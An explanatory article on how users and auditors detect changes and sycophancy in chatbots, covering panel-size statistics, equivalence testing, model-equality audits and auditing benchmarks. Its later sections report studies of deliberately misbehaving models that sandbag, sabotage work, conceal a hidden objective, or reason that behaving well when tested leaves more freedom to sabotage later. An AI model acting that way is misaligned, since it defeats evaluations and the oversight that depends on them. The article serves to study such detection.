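The participants had better clues than the ones they used. After each search, a page showed them how many results they had received and how long they had waited, next to the same figures for the previous search. The old model returned far more pictures than the new one, so the number of results alone would probably have revealed most changes. For some participants, the researchers also slowed one of the models by 12 seconds. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time had a significant effect on whether participants recognised a change.

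Participants relied mainly on how accurate the model seemed, which depended heavily on how the search had gone. Each picture they judged to show the same person raised their accuracy rating by about 24 points on the 200-point scale. But some portraits had no match in the database, so a search could go badly with either model. Similarly, a programmer who gives Claude a harder task than yesterday's can wrongly conclude that the model has got worse.

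Participants' behaviour reflected the real changes better than their reports did. With the new model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results per search and made one fewer comparison, though this was partly because the model gave them fewer results. When they merely believed the model had changed, they scrolled through two more results and otherwise worked much as before.

Companies can look for similar signs in usage data. Tibo reports that the Codex team tested whether users were more likely to stop using the tool after particular hardware had served their requests, and the analysis gave some support to the finding that older machines performed worse. This method could work for faults that frustrate people, but it could mislead companies about a sycophantic update, because users who enjoy the flattery may stay longer.

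## How large a panel does a valid test need?

Before asking people to spot a change planted in a chatbot, researchers have to decide how many judgments to collect. The number depends on the smallest difference the test should detect and on two risks. ISO calls the risk of reporting a difference when there is none the alpha-risk, and the risk of missing a real difference the beta-risk. Researchers commonly set the alpha-risk at 5% and the beta-risk at 20%, which gives the test a power of 80%.

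### From a difference to a number of judgments

Suppose n people each make one forced choice. If they all guess, the share of correct answers will vary around p₀ = 50%, with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n). Only scores above chance count as evidence that people can tell, so the whole 5% risk goes on that side. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the test announces a difference when the score passes

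cutoff = p₀ + 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

If people do perceive something, the score will vary around a higher share, p₁. To pass the cutoff 80% of the time, p₁ has to lie 0.842 standard deviations above it:

cutoff = p₁ − 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the formula that Christensen also derives:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

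At a d′ of 1, people get 76.0% of forced choices right. The top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.427 = 1.182, and the bottom is 0.260. Their ratio is 4.54, which squares to 20.6, so the test needs about 21 judgments. In a triangle test, chance is 33.3%, and people with the same d′ get 41.8% right. The top of the fraction hardly changes (1.190), but the bottom falls to 0.085, so the test needs about 200 judgments.

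| Design | Correct at d′ = 1 | Judgments needed | Correct at d′ = 0.5 | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-item forced choice | 76% | 21 | 64% | 79 |
| Tetrad | 49% | 56 | 38% | about 710 |
| Triangle | 42% | 198 | 36% | about 2,740 |

Halving d′ roughly quadruples the panel size needed for a forced-choice test but multiplies it by almost 14 for a triangle test, because triangle scores barely rise above chance until d′ is fairly large.

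The bell curve is only an approximation, because the number of correct answers must be whole. An exact calculation gives 23 judgments for the forced choice at a d′ of 1, since 21 provide a power of only 78%. Adding judgments can slightly reduce the power. For a triangle test at a d′ of 0.9, Christensen finds a power of 80.2% with 297 judgments and 77.4% with 300. The power stays above 80% only from 318 judgments upwards.

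Many of the differences in earlier sections are smaller than this. Detecting 55% correct against 50% (a d′ of about 0.18) takes (1.241 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 620 judgments. Detecting Salvi and colleagues' subtle persuasion, with a d′ of roughly 0.14, would take about 1,000.

Food companies usually work with much smaller panels. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2004, since replaced), tests for a difference often use 18 to 36 people. With 36 people, a triangle test would detect a d′ of 1 only about 20% of the time. That may be acceptable for a biscuit, because the company mostly worries about changes that many customers would taste. Bo and colleagues' 24 students would have been just enough to detect a d′ of 1 if the interviewer had made each of them say which chatbot agreed more.

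### When a panel finds nothing

Suppose 20 people compare an old and a new chatbot, and 12 of them correctly pick the one that agrees more. Significance requires at least 15 correct picks, so this result is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct picks runs from 36% to 81%, and 81% corresponds to a d′ above 1.2. If the true d′ were 0.5, a test with 20 people would miss the difference about four times out of five.

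Showing that two models are close enough takes an equivalence test. ISO calls two products similar when any perceptible differences are so small that people can use the products interchangeably. The researcher must set a number, called the margin, for how small is small enough. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to check whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

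Showing that the share in a forced choice lies between 45% and 55% takes about 850 judgments if the true share is exactly 50%. If the true share is 52%, it takes about 1,700, because the distance to the nearer limit falls from five points to three. Christensen gives a similar example for a duo-trio test, in which people say which of two samples matches a reference. If nobody can tell the samples apart, a company with 100 judgments has a 96% chance of showing that fewer than a third of people can. If a fifth of people can, which is still within the limit, the chance falls to 38%.

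The researcher must fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone who finds a difference of 3 points, with an interval from 1 to 5, could choose a margin of 6 and declare equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it uses them only to report which effects the data exclude. One comparison, with 33 items, produced an estimate close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations) but could exclude only effects larger than 0.43, so the paper advises readers to treat it as inconclusive.

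Choosing a margin requires judging how large a difference matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points to compare eight similar models, because the gap to the next group of models is 30 to 48 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 points between the two languages. It describes four models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" because they passed despite detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points.

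A margin of 10 percentage points may be reasonable for puzzles, but a test of ruinous advice that used it could treat models that endorse 1% and 9% of bad plans as equivalent. It is better to choose the margin by starting from the harm a provider would accept. Each percentage point means 10,000 more bad answers per million conversations.

Developers seldom state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original, and found no margin declared in advance for any of them. Singh also shows that similar averages can hide differences. Two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on a further 8.5%. Two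 chatbots with the same average rate of sycophancy could likewise flatter different people about different things.

Singh calculates that, with so much disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That many problems would give only 60% power, not the 80% Singh intends, and reaching 80% takes about 3,780. The formula gives too low a number because it allows for chance pushing the result past only one end of the margin, when chance can push it past either end if the versions are truly equal.

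### How many conversations reveal a rare fault?

All these numbers assume that a typical answer contains something to perceive. If a chatbot misbehaves in 1% of conversations, one conversation has a 99% chance of showing nothing, and n conversations have a chance of 0.99ⁿ. To see the fault at least once with 95% probability, a tester has to bring this down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

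That makes 299 conversations. By the same calculation, if a fault never appears in n conversations, its rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. Fifty clean conversations therefore show only that the rate is probably below roughly 6%. Peh and colleagues use this calculation to decide how many times to run an AI on a test question before concluding that it can't pass alone.

The formula assumes that each conversation independently has the same 1% chance of going wrong, but some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that many prompts have a small chance of producing bad behaviour, and that much of the risk after release comes from the riskiest prompts. Suppose a chatbot always flatters people on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. A tester who repeats ten prompts 30 times each holds 300 conversations but still has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰)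 of missing the fault.

Repeating prompts also matters, because a model may behave well on the first try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times with random variation. Innocuous changes in a request's wording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

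Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by making a copy of the model less safe, so that bad answers become common. They then correct for how much more probable the copy makes each answer. This method takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples on their tests of harmful behaviour, and it also works for sycophancy. But it requires changing the model's internal workings, which ordinary chatbot users can't do.

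### Telling 1% from 3%

Seeing a fault once doesn't show which of two models is worse. Suppose one flatters unduly in 1% of conversations and the other in 3%, and a perfect judge checks every conversation. The difference between the two measured rates has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n, where n is the number of conversations per model. Either model could be the worse one, so the 5% risk is split between both directions and 1.645 becomes 1.96. For 80% power,

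n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 765

The judge would find about 8 bad conversations from one model and 23 from the other.

Real judges miss faults and raise false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate and the rate at which a judge flags answers:

flag rate = false alarm rate + (hit rate − false alarm rate) × true rate

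Take a judge who catches half of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. This is a d′ of 1.28, better than most people in the experiments described so far. The judge will flag 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 10.4% of conversations with the better model and 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 11.2% with the worse one. Putting these rates into the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.104 × 0.896 + 0.112 × 0.888) ÷ 0.008² ≈ 23,600

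The judge's mistakes shrink the measured difference between the models from 2 points to 0.8, which multiplies the required n by 6.25. The false alarms also add random variation, which multiplies n by a further factor of almost five. The judge's raw counts are nearly the same for both models, even though one is three times as sycophantic as the other.

A stricter or more lenient threshold hardly helps. With the same d′, the test would need about 21,900 conversations per model at a false alarm rate of 5% and about 26,000 at 1%. Having an expert check every conversation that the judge flags helps far more. If the expert removes all the false alarms, the measured rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, and the test needs only about 1,550 conversations per model. The expert would read about 335 of these across both models. The judge still misses half the faults, but these misses weaken the comparison less than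 the false alarms did.

Researchers can also correct the measured rate afterwards by solving the equation above for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for AI judges, and includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the confidence interval. Those error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose quality is already known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make the corrected estimates unstable, and that comparisons become unreliable if the judge is more accurate on one model than on the other.

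This second problem could easily arise with sycophancy. Suppose two models both flatter users unduly in 1% of conversations, but one has a warmer tone, and the judge's false alarm rate is 11% for the warmer model and 10% for the other. The judge will then flag 11.4% of the warmer model's conversations and 10.4% of the other's. That gap is wider than the one a real threefold difference produced in the example above. A researcher would need about 14,700 verified clean conversations per model to detect a one-point difference in false alarm rates.

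### A hundred weak judges

If one person barely perceives sycophancy, a crowd might do better. Suppose n people with the same d′ rate how sycophantic an answer seems, and a researcher averages their ratings. The distance between good and bad answers stays the same, but individual errors partly cancel. If the errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n times that of one person, so

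pooled d′ = d′ × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each person has a d′ of 0.3 and their errors are independent, 100 people together reach a d′ of 0.3 × √100 = 3, which is close to perfect. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.05, the 100 people are equivalent to 100 ÷ 5.95 = 16.8 independent people, and the pooled d′ falls to 0.3 × √16.8 = 1.23.

A larger crowd cannot do much better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number of judges can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20 here. The pooled d′ therefore stays below 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, even with a million people. Their errors correlate because they read the same answer, and a confident tone or an invented statistic can mislead many of them at once. The calculation assumes that people report how strong their impression is, and a plain yes or no loses some of that information.

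AI judges can be much more alike than this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and five of the judges provided 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all been wrong together. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of judges who each have a d′ of 0.3 could not exceed a d′ of 0.48, however large the panel.

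### Why people, prompts and answers must all vary

Pooling helps people judge a particular answer, but a comparison of two models also has to hold for answers nobody has read yet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Collecting more answers to each question averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, collecting unlimited answers to each question would remove only two thirds of the variance.

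In a human panel there are three such sources of luck. Some people are consistently better at noticing flattery, some prompts bring it out more, and some of the sampled answers happen to be worse than others. Roughly,

variance of the result = people's share ÷ number of people + prompts' share ÷ number of prompts + answers' share ÷ number of answer pairs + the rest ÷ number of judgments

Suppose, for illustration, that people account for 10% of the variance in a single judgment, prompts for 10%, sampled answers for 5%, and everything else for 75%. The table shows how much information 1,000 judgments would then provide.

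| Plan | People | Prompts | Answer pairs | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the same pair | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| One person reads everything | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 people read the same ten pairs | 100 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 200 people read five new pairs each | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | about 560 |

Treating the third plan's 1,000 judgments as independent would make the confidence interval about four times too narrow. Collecting more judgments on the same ten pairs would barely make the estimate more precise.

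Repeated judgments by one person are not independent, because that person brings the same knowledge, taste and threshold to each of them. Someone who takes warmth for a sign of sycophancy will do so every time. People also learn or get tired during the test. If any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m judgments from each person carry as much information as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 judgments per person carry as much information as about 7 independent ones, or 29% of the number collected.

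The correlations can be much higher when a model repeats a task. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI-written code, each model did each of 36 tasks 13 times. The repetition inflated the variance by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure. At 12.4, the 13 runs of a task gave little more information than one run. The study's power calculation had assumed independent runs, so the researchers had to discard it and treat each task as a single observation. One effect of 27.6 points then fell below the smallest effect the study could reliably detect (34.9 points).

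Questions can also come in groups. Miller found that standard errors on a reading test were three times as large when the calculation allowed for many questions sharing a passage. Prompts about the same café, or written from the same template, would probably need a similar correction.

A test needs less data if both models answer the same prompts, because a researcher can then compare them prompt by prompt, and the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels out. Miller calculates that this removes a third of the variance when the two models' scores correlate at 0.5.

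### A specimen protocol for sycophancy

Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new model is more sycophantic than the old one, and whether users would notice. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021) now covers products other than food and drink, but the triangle test is too insensitive for this comparison. The plan below uses forced choices instead.

1. Write down the main question, "Which answer agrees more with the person who asked?", and the margin. Here the provider treats the models as equivalent for users if between 45% and 55% of choices fall on the new model. It should also say why a difference of that size would be harmless.

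2. Write 320 prompts in which a user holds a mistaken belief, and have experts confirm the mistake. Use many subjects and no common template. Bo and colleagues' chatbots differed clearly only when the student was wrong, so prompts from users who are right would mostly dilute the result.

3. Collect five answers to each prompt from each model, on several days and from fresh accounts, and record the dates and settings. This gives 1,600 pairs. Remove the models' names, label the answers with random three-digit codes, as ISO recommends for food samples, and shuffle which one appears on the left.

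4. Recruit 960 ordinary users and divide them at random into three groups of 320. One group answers the main question. Another says which answer would serve the person worse, and the last says which answer they would rather get. Separate groups keep one choice from biasing the next. Each person reads five pairs from five different prompts, and each pair gets one reader per group.

5. Try the procedure on about 40 people first and estimate how much people, prompts and answers vary. With the illustrative shares above, 1,600 judgments per group are worth about 890 independent ones. That is enough to detect a true share of 55%, which takes 620, and to show equivalence if the true share is 50%, which takes 850. If the pilot shows more variation, add people and prompts together.

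6. Measure the models' behaviour separately, in 1,550 ordinary conversations per model. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote them flags suspicious ones, and an expert checks every flag. If the reviewer catches half the faults with either model, this has an 80% chance of distinguishing 1% from 3%. Without this step, nobody could tell whether users missed a real difference or there was none to notice.

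7. Analyse the choices with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and prompts vary along with the difference between the chatbots. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such models for automated tests. If the provider tests several outcomes, it should also correct for the extra chances of a false alarm, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do.

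8. Publish the margin, the planned and actual sample sizes, and every answer and judgment, so that others can repeat the analysis. Singh recommends much the same for claims about compressed models.

With 890 effective judgments, the 90% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the result. The provider should decide in advance how to read it:

| 90% interval for the share choosing the new model | Conclusion |
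|---|---|
| 51.2% to 56.8% | People can tell that the new model agrees more |
| 47.2% to 52.8% | Any difference is within the margin |
| 49.7% to 55.3% | Undecided |

To show both that people can tell the models apart and that the difference is within the margin, the confidence interval must fit between 50% and 55%. That takes more than about 1,080 effective judgments.

If the experts find the new model more sycophantic, but the group that judged which answer serves the person worse picked the new model's answer well under 50% of the time, then people took the flattery for good advice.

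## Can statistical tests and trained auditors find what users miss?

Comparing two chatbots with human readers takes hundreds of people because each reader notices so little. A computer can compare the answers directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* because many companies rent out access to models they didn't make, and customers can't see what is running. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with enough computing power can run an original copy and check whether a paid service gives the same kind of answers.

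### Measuring the distance between two services

The test works like the degree-of-difference test for uneven foods, which uses pairs from the same product to show how much variation is normal. The auditor sends the same prompts to services A and B several times, and a computer scores how similar the answers to each prompt are. Gao and colleagues simply count the positions at which two answers have the same token. From these counts they calculate a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

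distance = average similarity of two answers from A + average similarity of two answers from B − 2 × average similarity of one answer from A and one from B

Suppose two answers from A match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from B match at 14, and an answer from A and an answer from B match at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both services ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

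To find out how large the distance gets by chance, the computer pools the answers to each prompt, reassigns the labels A and B at random, and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 20 of the repeats give a distance of 4 or more, chance alone would produce such a result about 2% of the time, and the auditor concludes that the services differ.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each, or 250 per service. They used a statistical test to compare five open models with altered versions of themselves. Some versions were compressed, and others were watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test almost always detected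 a completely different model, but it was weaker on close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (76%).

The test can also detect extra training on an unrelated subject. After a model was briefly trained on programming examples, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. So an auditor may be able to detect an update without knowing what it was meant to change.

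In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

### Missed changes and false alarms

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for compressed versions of small models. The test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' median also covers watermarks and stronger compression, which may explain part of the gap.

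*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gets more information from each request. It sends each question once to the service and 100 times to a copy of the original model, then ranks the answers by how unlikely their words are under the original model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its ranks over 100 questions should spread evenly. This test usually beat the older one at detecting models compressed to 4 bits per number, but neither test reliably detected Gemma or Mistral models compressed less, to 8 bits.

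Missing such a change is often harmless. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, a compressed Llama 3 70B correctly answered 77.8% of exam questions across many subjects, compared with 78.2% for the original. However, compression lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

The software a company uses to run a model can cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues ran the same two small models on several services and on their own computers. The outputs never matched exactly, even though the models always chose the most probable token. They warn that such differences can produce false results even with a reputable provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues traced one alarm to a service that left out the space at the start of its answers. This shifted every character by one position, and the older test reported a difference in every trial. After they restored the space, the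 test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

### Two methods from October 2026

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for harmless variation by measuring it beforehand. They run an original copy of the model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest company might use, such as different temperatures or a default system prompt. They then calculate how improbable each answer from the service being tested is under the original model. After adjusting for temperature, they count the answers whose improbability exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations. The service fails only if this count is higher than honest settings normally produce. In one part of the study, the limit was 7 answers out of 200.

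On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, 200 requests gave a power (the chance of detecting the substitution) of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. An accidental fault can affect a similar share of requests, as Claude's routing error did at its worst. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test had no power on short answers when Mei and colleagues required them to tolerate the same honest settings.

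The previous release of the advertised model was the hardest to detect, and it is also the one that matters most for spotting silent updates. When it supplied a tenth of the answers, the test's power was 0.33 for short answers and 0.69 for long ones. When Mei and colleagues got the old release from its developer's platform, the power for long answers never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and the old release supplying a quarter of the answers. They designed the method for services that mix two models, so these figures don't show how well it would detect a complete replacement.

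In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a service's answers with those of the official service, so their method also works for models whose weights are secret. They ask both services to choose from a short list, for example of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others. If the official service picks 7 in 60% of its answers and another service picks it in 35%, about 50 answers from the second service are enough to show the difference.

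An audit runs each of five such prompts 50 times and costs less than five cents. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four advertised models they analysed most closely, the audit's verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time.

Some small changes of settings, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, also triggered the test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether a discrepancy comes from another model, an added tool or a different set-up. This may not matter much to an ordinary user, because a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour just as a new model can. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar distance test to AI agents, which act through tools such as a web search. It compares which tools the agents choose.

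### Different, but is it worse?

The distance between two services is the same in either direction, so it can't show which one is worse. It is also a poor measure of how much the difference matters. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. In one case, both versions failed almost every task, but the distance was large because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

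A rare fault barely affects the distance. Suppose an update makes a chatbot flatter users in 2% of its answers and changes nothing else. The distance is then 0.0004 (0.02²) times what it would be if the chatbot flattered users in every answer. But the training that caused the flattery would probably change other answers too, and the test might detect those changes. If it did, the woman with the café would know that her chatbot had changed, but not whether its advice had got worse.

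Proof of which model is running would not help a user detect subtle misbehaviour, because a correctly identified model can still be sycophantic. Cai and colleagues describe computer chips that can provide this proof, with less than a 3% loss of total output when many requests arrive at once.

An auditor can make the test more relevant by changing how it measures similarity between answers. Gao and colleagues mention using whether an answer passes an automatic check. An auditor could also rate how far each answer goes along with the user. The distance between the two models is then the squared difference between their average ratings, and the averages show which model agrees more. But this is an ordinary comparison of averages, so it needs as many conversations as any other, and the auditor has to decide in advance to measure agreement.

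### Testing for a named fault

In a behavioural evaluation, researchers choose a fault, write prompts that are likely to bring it out, and score the answers. The scores show directly which of two models has more of the fault. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used software to generate 50 scenarios for each fault it studied and an AI classifier to score the replies from 0 to 10.

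Software can also design evaluations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that 88% of the evaluations its agent built measured what they were supposed to. An evaluation still covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

Automated comparison can suggest differences between models that researchers can then test with a forced choice. In a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. It inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompts. This approach requires access to the internals of both versions, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. Knowing the subject of the training also doesn't show whether it did harm.

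### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies have often used AI agents instead. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in 2025.

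*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, then questioned each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
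|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of 50 conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| A version of the model with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they need more control over the model than a chat app gives. Tools that use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained most effectively against confessing.

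Some tools failed because the investigator used them badly. When it had the other agent's conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and many of those questions were about ideas from the conversations. It could also notice a behaviour but misname it, as when one model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation and the investigator called this sycophancy.

How easily the investigator found sycophancy depended on its form. Chat alone was enough to identify a model that flattered everyone. A model that agreed with users even when they were wrong was harder to find. The investigator caught it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 of 64 with the other agent's conversations as well. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat, but when a helper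 made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

Success rates like these may overstate how well real audits would do. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the investigator could not raise a false alarm about a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted faults may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training. However, a stronger investigator would probably have found more.

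### When some of the models are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and their partners trained five models, two of which sandbagged. Auditors had 160 person-hours to find those two, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three models that did not sandbag, so they classified only one of the five correctly.

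The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of five correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. The exercise can't establish an error rate with only five models and one team of auditors, but it shows that experts who know there is something to find can become too quick to conclude that a model is misbehaving.

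Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to examine its reports. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 32 attempts.

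The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they had little effect on the averages, much as Claude's routing error barely affected average test scores. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

Detecting a sycophantic chatbot is probably between these two exercises in difficulty. Nobody has trained it to hide its sycophancy, but agreeing with a weak business plan is much harder to notice than deleting a colleague's data.

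### Models that recognise a test

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained considered whether a situation was real or a test before it refused an unauthorised request. It wrote that refusing in a test might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. A model that recognises tests more often may also look better behaved than one that is safer in ordinary use.

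Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic by giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested this in audits for cheating on programming tasks. The share of comparisons in which an audit conversation was judged more realistic than a real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. If each comparison was a forced choice between the two, d′ fell from about 2.4 to 0.6. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, so the artificial look of the earlier ones had probably not distorted that result much.

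## What does choosing models by feel mean for oversight?

Auditors can find faults that users miss, but a company has less reason to hire them if its customers never complain. As Itzhak and colleagues' survey suggests, many AI enthusiasts judge models by how the answers feel. If ordinary users do the same and miss subtle misbehaviour, competition between companies may do little to reduce it. The argument has four steps:

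1. Users often don't notice that a model flatters, errs or steers them, and some who notice flattery enjoy it.
2. Their choices, ratings and complaints therefore don't punish these faults, and sometimes reward them.
3. Companies use those choices, ratings and complaints to train models and to decide which ones to release.
4. Companies that follow them will keep the faults or make them worse.

### Does the market punish hidden faults?

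Salvi and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that users don't notice hidden promotion. The evidence that people like sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that they fail to notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who got sycophantic replies rated themselves about 13% more likely to return for advice. They gave these ratings after a single conversation, though, and some might tire of a chatbot that never disagrees.

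Flattery can help a company keep more users overall even if it drives some away. Suppose a chatbot endorses a bad plan for 1% of its million users, or 10,000 people. If 5% of them notice and half of those leave, the company loses 250 users. Flattery offsets that loss if it keeps 250 others who would otherwise have left, or one in every 4,000 users. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how flattery can retain anyone who enjoys the praise while losing only the people who notice the harm.

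Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them, as with some car repairs. Pension advice is similar. The café owner can't easily switch to a more honest chatbot if she never learns that the first one misled her.

Companies train their systems on users' reactions. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each question. The router keeps learning from when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. The correctness signal should limit the damage on factual questions, but it can't help much with requests for advice that have no agreed answer.

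The claim that choosing models by feel makes them worse has weaker support. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which Reddit commenters had judged the user to be in the wrong. These results are consistent with the claim, but they don't show that competition caused the sycophancy.

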